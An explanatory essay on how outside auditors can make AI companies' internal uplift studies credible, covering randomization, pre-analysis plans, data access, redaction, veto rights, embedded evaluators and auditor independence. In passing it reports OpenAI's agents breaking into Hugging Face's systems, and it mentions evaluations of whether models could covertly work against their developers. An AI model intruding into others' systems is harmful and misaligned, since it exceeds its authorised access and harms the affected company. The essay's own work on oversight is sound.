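# Making AI developers' internal uplift studies credible: preregistration, outside randomization and audit

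## What an internal uplift study claims and why outsiders doubt it

An uplift study estimates how much access to AI changes people's output or speed, compared with working without AI or with a weaker AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six dealt with biology and 15 were randomized trials, the design used to test drugs.

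AI companies now study how much their own models speed up the people who build the next ones. The results matter to people outside the company too, because faster AI research could bring dangerous capabilities before the safeguards against them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) weighs this risk against the chance that AI's benefits also come sooner. In an internal study, the company is the *developer*, and it times the work of its own engineers or researchers.

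An outsider cannot repeat an internal uplift study, because that would take the company's staff, code and computing clusters, and often a model that nobody else has. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that the models behind the gains METR described were unreleased. An outside body can still control or check parts of a study that the company runs. Such a body is an *auditor*.

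Developers already publish a good deal about how AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, and cites a staff poll in which the median estimate was that AI raises output about fourfold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers contributing code faster and running more experiments, and OpenAI published more measurements in November. These are counts and opinions that the companies gathered about themselves.

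### What random assignment adds

If a developer simply compares the tasks on which its engineers used AI with the tasks on which they did not, it cannot separate the effect of AI from the engineers' reasons for using it. Engineers choose when to use AI. They may use it on routine work, which would have gone quickly anyway, or only once they are stuck, which makes the AI tasks look slow.

Statisticians think of every task as having two possible durations: the hours it would take with AI, Y(1), and the hours it would take without, Y(0). The effect of AI on that task is the difference. Nobody ever observes both, because an engineer who has fixed a bug cannot fix it again for the first time. So researchers give up on the single task and estimate the average. They let chance decide which tasks engineers do with AI (the *AI arm*) and which they do without (the *no-AI arm*). A coin toss has nothing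 to do with how hard a task is or who does it. Over many tosses the two arms therefore end up with much the same mix of hard and easy tasks, and the average time in the no-AI arm stands in for what the AI arm would have taken without AI:

average Y in the AI arm − average Y in the no-AI arm ≈ average of Y(1) − Y(0)

The approximation sign covers chance error, which a statistician can measure, but not the other things that may go wrong, and an AI company is an awkward place to run an experiment about AI. For the comparison to be valid, one task's assignment must not change how long another task takes. But an engineer may use AI to write a tool that a colleague then uses in the no-AI arm, which Paskov and colleagues call spillover. They also describe contamination, in which people in the no-AI arm quietly use the chatbot. One of their experts expected far more cheating than in a drug trial,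 where the control group can seldom get the drug. Both problems usually shrink the measured effect because the no-AI arm gets some of AI's benefit.

The treatment also has to stay the same throughout the study, but companies change models and safety filters partway through, sometimes without notice. Engineers also can't be kept from knowing whether they have AI, so the result reflects what people expect of AI as well as its actual effect.

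### Why a faster task need not mean faster AI progress

Suppose a developer gets all of this right and shows that AI halves the time its engineers need for a coding task. It has not shown that its models will improve twice as fast. Let *p* be the share of working time that goes to the part of the job that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

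1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding takes half the working time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times faster. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the job would go only twice as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports that it has already run into it, because its engineers produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI also expects overall progress to increase less than its counts of code and experiments.

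The formula holds the job fixed, but in practice people change what they do. When code takes less effort to write, engineers write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, and much of it may be worth less. The discussion around an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some of his colleagues dispute, includes the example of a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

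The METR assessment shows how far self-reported productivity gains can exceed the speedup in AI progress. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, while the company's benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the first came from informal polls and interviews about the newest model, while the second is an average over a year in which most of the help came from weaker models. Still, it would be a serious mistake to read the 12-fold figure as a rate of AI progress.

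Even the rate of progress is in dispute. IFP, a US think tank, noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a new and steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An uplift study cannot settle that disagreement, because it estimates how long certain people take to do certain tasks. A developer can report that estimate honestly and readers can still draw a false conclusion from it.

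### Reasons to want a high figure, and reasons to want a low one

Developers have a commercial reason to report a high figure. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding tools that their own engineers use, so a large internal speed-up advertises the product. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results on research benchmarks to share them for marketing and recruiting, and think companies could withhold weak results or report them selectively. Investors also read these figures, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, in what NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* said could be the largest public offering ever.

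Safety policy can give a company a reason to report a low figure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share-listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

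When the threshold is a factor of two, a small difference in the estimate can decide whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions and said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, NDTV reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

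None of this shows that anyone deliberately skewed a number. According to Brinsa, the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would be an honest reason for writing "not yet". But a reader who sees only the public sentence cannot tell whether the judgement was honest or merely convenient. METR could not help readers tell, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

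Companies also have other motives to skew results in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that a finding that AI does better alone than with people could feed public fears about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion, while a finding that AI needs people beside it could undercut the marketing of AI agents. Sceptics therefore can't correct for bias by reducing every figure by, say, a fifth, as they could if they knew that every company exaggerated. The motives conflict, and which one is stronger may change with the audience or the quarter.

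### How a result can mislead

Much of what goes wrong is honest error. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and found that its survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was a problem, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR had seen this last difficulty in its own 2025 randomized trial, in which engineers believed that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had lengthened it by 19%, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Chan and colleagues add that novelty can inflate people's estimates, and that the same people may underestimate the tools once they take them for granted.

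Measured times and random assignment remove the errors of self-assessment. But they do little to stop someone who wants a particular answer, and people who merely hope for one still have many ways to skew the result without meaning to. The table lists five ways a developer's result can mislead. Each can happen innocently or deliberately, and the published figure looks the same either way.

| What goes wrong | In good faith | On purpose | Control |
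|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claim afterwards | An analyst tries several outcomes and writes up the clearest | A manager picks the outcome that gives the figure he wants | A pre-analysis plan, which fixes hypotheses, outcomes, exclusions and model before anyone sees results |
| Choosing who gets AI | Team leads give AI to the tasks that seem to suit it | Staff steer easy tasks into one arm | The auditor draws the assignments and reveals each one only after the task is irrevocably in the study |
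| Losing records | Engineers abandon hard tasks or forget to log them | Staff drop slow tasks from one arm | The auditor checks the records against its own assignment list and asks about every gap |
| Altering records | Someone fills in hours from memory or tidies up an odd value | Staff edit hours once they know the arm | The auditor analyses data as the company's systems first captured them, and compares a sample with independent traces |
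| Publishing only favourable studies | Nobody finds time to write up a dull result | The company shelves the study that came out wrong | The company registers each study before it starts, and the auditor has the right to publish |

A careful reader of a single study is least likely to catch the problem in the last row, because the evidence is a study the reader has never heard of. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their experts, and the teams behind three of them did not expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons. Only one of the people interviewed worked at an AI company, although the researchers had repeatedly tried to recruit more. Published results can also lack detail. One expert complained that readers of developers' model reports often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week for the task. METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's February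 report, which relied substantially on internal evaluations, internal monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could see only in summary.

A developer can get the answer it wants without falsifying any records. If it wants a low uplift figure, it can be lax about enforcing the no-AI arm. If engineers in that arm sometimes use AI, the measured difference between the arms shrinks, even though every logged hour is accurate. Random assignment does not prevent this, so somebody has to check whether engineers followed their assignments.

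### An invented study

A hypothetical study shows how large these problems are compared with chance variation. A developer enrolls 40 engineers, who each work through 20 tasks. Ten of each engineer's tasks are randomly assigned to the AI arm and ten to the no-AI arm, giving 400 tasks per arm. The outcome is the natural logarithm of the hours each task takes.

Logarithms suit task times for two reasons. Most tasks take a few hours but a few take weeks, and those long tasks would dominate a plain average. People also think about speed in proportions, and on the logarithmic scale a cut from 10 hours to 5 counts as much as a cut from 2 hours to 1, since both lower the natural logarithm by 0.69, the logarithm of 2. A difference *d* between the arms converts back into a ratio of typical times as e^*d*, where e is about 2.718. For example, a difference of −0.22 gives a ratio of 0.80, or 20% less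 time with AI.

Within each arm, the log hours an engineer spends on the invented tasks have a standard deviation of 1.0, so about two thirds of the tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the engineer's typical time. The engineers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25), so an engineer who is one standard deviation slower than average takes 1.65 times as long as a typical colleague. Because every engineer does ten tasks in each arm, these personal differences cancel when the developer compares the arms, and only the spread of 1.0 remains.

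The *standard error* is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the true value that comes from luck alone. For an average of *n* tasks it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of *n*, and for a difference between two averages one adds the squares:

√(1.0²/400 + 1.0²/400) = √0.005 ≈ 0.07

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors, here 0.14, to either side of the estimate. If the developer repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. If the invented study's estimate is −0.22, the interval runs from −0.36 to −0.08, and the developer can report that AI cuts the time taken by 20%, with anything from 8% to 30% compatible with the data.

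That interval accounts only for chance in the draw and in the tasks. Suppose that AI made no difference in the invented study, and that somebody deleted the 30 slowest of the 400 records in the AI arm. If log hours follow a bell curve, their average over the remaining 370 records would fall by about 0.17. The study would then show a time saving of 16%, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, even though fewer than 4% of its 800 records had been deleted. If AI did save 16%, deleting the 30 slowest records from the no-AI arm instead would remove nearly all of the measured saving, and a developer that needed to stay under a threshold could report that it had found no effect.

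## Agreeing access, roles and publication rights before the study

An auditor that kept its own record of the 800 assignments in the invented study would notice that 30 tasks were missing. But it can keep that record, and tell the public about the missing tasks, only if the developer agrees. The auditor should get that agreement before the first task enters the study, because once the developer has seen a result, it knows which clauses could hurt it.

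Auditors seldom have much leverage over AI companies, which "have all the bargaining power", as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and then got four days. Outside evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work. An uplift study runs for months, which gives a company many more chances to cut the auditors' time, so the contract needs to set dates as well as rights.

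AEF-1 alone would not give an uplift auditor enough access, because the evidence in an uplift study consists largely of engineers' working records. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), AEF-1 sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people involved.

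### Who does what

The table shows one workable way to divide the work. *Raw data* are the original, uncleaned records, and *data lock* is the point after which any change to a study record must be logged.

| Task | Responsible party | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the pre-analysis plan | The developer drafts; the auditor must agree before registration | Every draft, and any trial data behind it |
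| Enter tasks in the study | Engineers and their team leads | Each task's description and time of entry, before anyone knows its arm |
| Assign tasks to arms | The auditor | Everything; the developer learns one assignment at a time |
| Hold the assignment list | The auditor | The whole list; the developer gets a copy after data lock |
| Store the raw data | The developer, on its own systems | Read-only access, on site if necessary |
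| Run the analysis | The auditor, with the registered code | The raw data and all results |
| Spot-check records | The auditor picks the sample; the developer supplies the evidence | Code history, AI usage logs and the engineers concerned |
| Redact the report | The developer proposes cuts within agreed categories; a named arbiter settles disputes | The full text and every proposed cut |
| Publish | The auditor, on an agreed date | The developer's comments, which it may also publish |

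The developer drafts the plan because it knows its engineers' daily work, so it is important that the auditor has the right to refuse a draft. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating an approach the company has already picked.

Companies will most resist the row on running the analysis, since raw records can reveal research secrets. When Meta studied the 2020 US election with outside academics, its own staff handled the raw data. A developer could propose the same arrangement, but readers would then have to trust the developer on the step they doubt.

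The contract should also cover time and staff. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (quoted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, Mother Jones, 2026).

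A developer may offer a large cleaned dataset in place of the original logs. Goyal and colleagues tested a similar trade-off using small neural networks as auditors. They varied the depth of each network's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make, and its size. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Deeper access was decisive, however, for catching a developer who had passed off the model's answer to a different input as the real one. These were toy classifiers and the parallel is loose, but the same probably holds for uplift data. Extra rows of cleaned data would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't reveal that someone had edited the recorded hours.

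### Redaction and veto

A veto gives a company more control over a report than a right to redact particular facts, because the company can stop publication entirely and readers may never learn that the report existed.

A veto can skew the published evidence even when every study is sound. Suppose that AI really saves 20% of the time in the invented study, a difference of −0.22 in log hours, and that the developer wants to stay below a threshold. It vetoes any result that shows a larger saving. Half of all possible results then disappear. On a bell curve, the results on one side of the centre lie on average 0.8 standard errors away from it, so the results that do appear average

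−0.22 + 0.8 × 0.07 ≈ −0.16

or a saving of 15%. Nobody has altered a record, and the auditor has made no mistake.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic held a general veto over what METR published. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, readers cannot know what a reviewer leaves out to avoid a veto. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one of the revision it expected, with an appendix on the differences. An uplift auditor could do the same whenever a developer revises its claims in response to an audit.

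METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, and they received a draft a week before publication for notice only. But each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. In a single-company uplift study, a silent withdrawal amounts to a veto. Publicly registering the study before it starts prevents the company from withdrawing silently, because readers can then ask what became of the study.

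Redactions can also be so broad that they work like a veto. Under the agreement described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls its own report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a clause would prevent many uplift studies from publishing their results, because the model is often unreleased. The agreement should therefore list what the developer may never cut: the estimate and its confidence interval, the number of tasks assigned and analysed in each arm, the exclusions, and every departure from the plan. The developer can safely remove task descriptions, code and model names. If the developer considers the estimate itself a secret, the auditor should learn this before the study and decline the job.

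Apollo Research, another evaluator working with OpenAI, obtained a useful limit on what OpenAI can ask it to remove. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

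Delaying publication can do some of the same damage as vetoing it. In September 2026, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing that time makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit. In an uplift estimate, only factual errors need fixing, and a week or two is enough to find them.

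### When the developer refuses access

Transluce has promised to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

An uplift auditor can often also calculate how much a refusal to share records might matter. Suppose the developer in the invented study provides records for all 400 tasks in the no-AI arm but withholds 30 of the 400 in the AI arm, which it says are too sensitive to show. Based on the 370 AI-arm records provided, the difference between the arms is −0.22, a saving of 20%. If the 30 missing tasks were the slowest in their arm, including them would shrink the difference to about −0.05, a saving of 5%. The auditor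 should publish both figures and the developer's reason for withholding the records. It should not write that it "found no evidence of selective reporting", because the developer did not let it check the missing records.

The audit should end if the developer withholds the assignment log or will not let the auditor see any raw data. The auditor would then have only the developer's summary, and putting its name on that would mislead readers more than having no auditor at all.

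### Levels of assurance

Readers also need a short way to tell a deep audit from a shallow one, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models. For the leading companies, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, with the auditor seeing more non-public information and examining the company as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues add that from AAL-2 upwards the auditor needs at least several months and the authority to interview staff. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

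The assurance levels (AALs) are designed for whole audits of safety and security, so matching them to the controls on an experiment takes some judgement. An auditor can approve and file a pre-analysis plan and randomly assign the tasks at AAL-1, because this requires little more than the plan and a list of task numbers. Running the analysis on raw data requires AAL-2. So do spot checks, because the auditor has to see code history and talk to engineers, and any serious attempt to verify a study after it has ended.

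No combination of these controls reaches AAL-4, because a developer that runs its own logging systems could still fabricate hours, code history and usage logs that agree with one another. With the controls in place, such a fraud would take a lot of work and more people would have to keep quiet about it.

### The promise to embed evaluators

For a while in the autumn of 2026, outsiders seemed likely to get far more access than this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such arrangements: outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its public release, while some of the worst risks may arise long before then, when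 the company uses it internally. The same argument applies to uplift studies, because uplift also arises in internal use.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models.

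OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

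Critics said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak with more employees. The critics are right about the access, since Transluce also says its terms are not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027, which should make it clearer whether the pilot is a first step or a retreat.

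For uplift claims, the subject matter is the more important limit. OpenAI's first phase deals with alignment and safeguards, and none of the four assessments, as announced, will check how much AI speeds up OpenAI's researchers. METR, an outside group, examined the same question at Anthropic in October, though without a randomized study.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied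 sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated grounds a pretext.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The leaders declined to argue the details in public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut off METR, but the November agreements suggest that it has not.

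Balesni then said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Whoever is right, an auditor has to plan for such fears, because spot checks depend on engineers who will explain why a task took nine hours or admit that they used AI in the no-AI arm. The agreement should therefore list the subjects that any engineer in the study may discuss with the auditor, provide a channel that managers cannot read, and commit the developer not to punish anyone who uses it. It should be just as explicit about what engineers may not share, since clear limits would have protected the company if OpenAI's account is correct, or Balesni if his is.

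### What the accord and the new laws reach

In the voluntary, one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI reads the accord as a commitment to independent assessments of its "safety controls". On that reading, the accord would not cover an advertised productivity gain. It would cover an uplift figure only where a developer uses the figure to decide on safeguards, as Anthropic does with its acceleration threshold.

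California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on auditing in September, according to CNBC. One creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The other sets up a state registry of AI auditors. A registry helps a developer find an auditor but does not by itself require anyone to check an uplift study, and a verification organization would check one only if the criteria covered uplift. Similarly, an auditor under the Illinois audit law checks whether a company follows its safety framework, and so examines an uplift figure only if the framework relies on it. For now, an auditor should assume that it has only the rights in its contract.

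### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It justified this by the urgency of the task, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture clearly does not meet that standard. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the conflict.

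An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on the company it audits. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it model access and free computing tokens, and it has disclosed that this encourages cordial relations. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that this led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes to leave out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

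Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a different objection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which is that many evaluation groups grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk, and their staff move between the same few organizations, funders and AI companies. This could lead an auditor of an uplift study to overestimate the speed-up, since people who fear rapid AI progress may more readily believe a large one. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess.

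Brundage and colleagues would manage these ties with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the verification organizations, also wants government oversight, because auditors that depend on the companies' fees might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Uplift studies have a further safeguard that most safety evaluations lack, a pre-analysis plan that binds the auditor as well as the company. An auditor that hopes for a high figure therefore cannot search for an outcome that produces one.

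## Choosing a comparison that can be measured and checked

A pre-analysis plan can bind the developer and the auditor only if it names the quantity they will estimate. The claim "AI speeds up our research" leaves open whose work it refers to, which tasks it covers, how to measure speed, and what to compare it with. An *estimand* specifies all four. In the invented study, the estimand could be the average difference in log hours between tasks on which engineers may use the company's current internal model and tasks on which they may use no generative AI, for all tasks that the 40 engineers enter over three months.

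Engineers who may use AI on a task do not always use it, so the study estimates the effect of having access. A task on which the engineer did not use the AI still counts in the AI arm.

The type of average matters even more. Suppose that nine tasks take an hour each without AI and a tenth takes 20 hours. AI halves the time for each of the nine short tasks but increases the time for the long one to 25 hours. On the logarithmic scale, the typical time falls by 45%, but the total rises from 29 hours to 29.5. Both figures are correct, so a developer that could choose between them after seeing the data could report either a large gain or a small loss. The invented study uses logarithms, so its plan should also commit the developer to reporting total hours.

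### Old tasks, new tasks and value

AI also changes what people work on, which makes it hard to say which tasks should count. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who has eight hours a day for writing documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour without AI. AI doubles her speed on code changes and doesn't speed up documents. Before AI, she wrote four of each per day. With AI, she still splits her time evenly and now writes four documents and eight code changes. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The value of her work rises by an amount between the two, for example 41% if value is the square root of the product of the two counts.

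The differences between these figures grow as AI improves. If a code change took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe the same ordering in a general model of someone who divides limited time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering may not hold when people misjudge where AI helps them, which they often do.

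A safety threshold should depend on value, but value has no natural unit. People also give very different answers about value and about speed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI made the work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Hours on a defined task are easier to check than value, so the developer should measure hours and state which tasks they cover.

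An auditor can help by checking when the tasks were written. If they come from a backlog written before the model arrived, the study estimates uplift on old tasks, which will usually understate the gain in value. If engineers propose tasks during the study, knowing that AI access will be randomized, they will choose a mixture of old and new tasks. METR thinks its own trials had such a mixture.

### Why nobody can randomize a company's pace

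Anthropic's acceleration threshold concerns the company's overall rate of progress, which is much broader than the time a task takes. In April 2026, the company wrote that AI had not come close to causing a lasting doubling of that rate (quoted in Kwa 2026). An experiment to test that claim would have to compare Anthropic, over a year or more, with a second Anthropic that had the same staff and computing power but no AI.

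Splitting the real company into one half with AI and one half without it would not work. Both halves would be building the same models, so a better training method found by the half with AI would also speed up the other half, and there would be only one rate of progress to measure.

People compare an AI company's current progress with its own past. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thinks that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. That second conclusion is a judgement, because there was no randomization to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed at Anthropic over the same period.

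A randomized study can supply one input to such a judgement, the amount by which AI speeds up researchers. Turning this into a rate of progress takes a model, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of R&D = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, researchers have to become 3.5 times as productive for R&D to go twice as fast. By Kwa's simplest calculation, based on Anthropic's counts of merged code, the company's researchers are 2.83 times as productive. This gives an R&D speed-up of 1.77, which is below the threshold. But if the first exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.55, the same productivity gain would give a speed-up of 2.07, which is above it. An experiment on engineers cannot show which exponent is right.

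The 20% time saving in the invented study means engineers work 1.25 times as fast. Even if that held for everything researchers do, Greenblatt's formula would give only a 13% increase in the pace of R&D. The developer should publish the measured effect separately from the estimated increase in R&D pace, and the auditor should vouch only for the measured effect.

### What a developer can randomize

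The table compares the main designs. A developer can combine some of them, for example by giving engineers a fixed task and randomly assigning them a stronger or a weaker model.

| Design | What it estimates | Main bias | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize tasks | Change in time on the tasks that engineers enter | Engineers hold back tasks on which AI helps most, so the estimate is too low | Engineers do half the entered tasks without AI |
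| Randomize engineers | Change in one person's work, including the choice of tasks | Keen AI users refuse to join or drop out | Half the engineers lose AI for the whole study |
| Randomize teams | Change in a team's work, including help and extra work for colleagues | Teams in different arms still share code and tools | Whole projects may fall behind |
| Stagger a rollout | Effect of getting a model earlier | Waiting teams put off work until they have the model | Some teams get the model a few weeks late |
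| Remove AI for short periods | Immediate loss when AI goes away | Engineers move suitable work to days with AI, so the estimate is too high | Lost output on the chosen days |
| Set fixed tasks | Change in time or quality on those tasks | Whoever picks the tasks can favour AI or handicap it | Engineers spend hours away from their normal work |
| Compare stronger with weaker AI | Gain from one model over another | Habits formed on one model favour it | Slower work in the weaker arm, and upkeep of the old model |

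### METR's experiment of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a well-designed study and the best-known example of task randomization. It recruited 16 engineers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The engineers listed real bugs and features that they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they had made these forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task.

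Because the coin toss came last, engineers could not define a task to suit the arm it was assigned to, for example by splitting one job into two. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished code changes, which can go up with AI even if nobody gets more done.

The engineers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, 136 in the AI arm and 110 in the no-AI arm. In the AI arm, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time. The engineers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. METR instead measured a 19% slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

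The engineers' forecasts were wrong about AI but useful for the analysis because they distinguished long tasks from short ones quite well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. By chance, the tasks in the AI arm were slightly harder. A plain comparison of average times shows a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for forecast difficulty reduces it to 19%. A company with a stake in the answer could have chosen whichever of these estimates it preferred if it had not fixed the method in advance, a difference of 15 percentage points.

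Becker and colleagues also collected screen recordings. In 54 of them, they found only three cases of an engineer breaking the rule against using AI. They caution against generalizing. The engineers knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to contribute, and people who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to sign up. The AI tools are also long out of date.

### How the second experiment lost its best cases

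METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). It covered more than 800 tasks by 10 engineers from the first experiment and 47 new recruits. With AI, tasks took the returning engineers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

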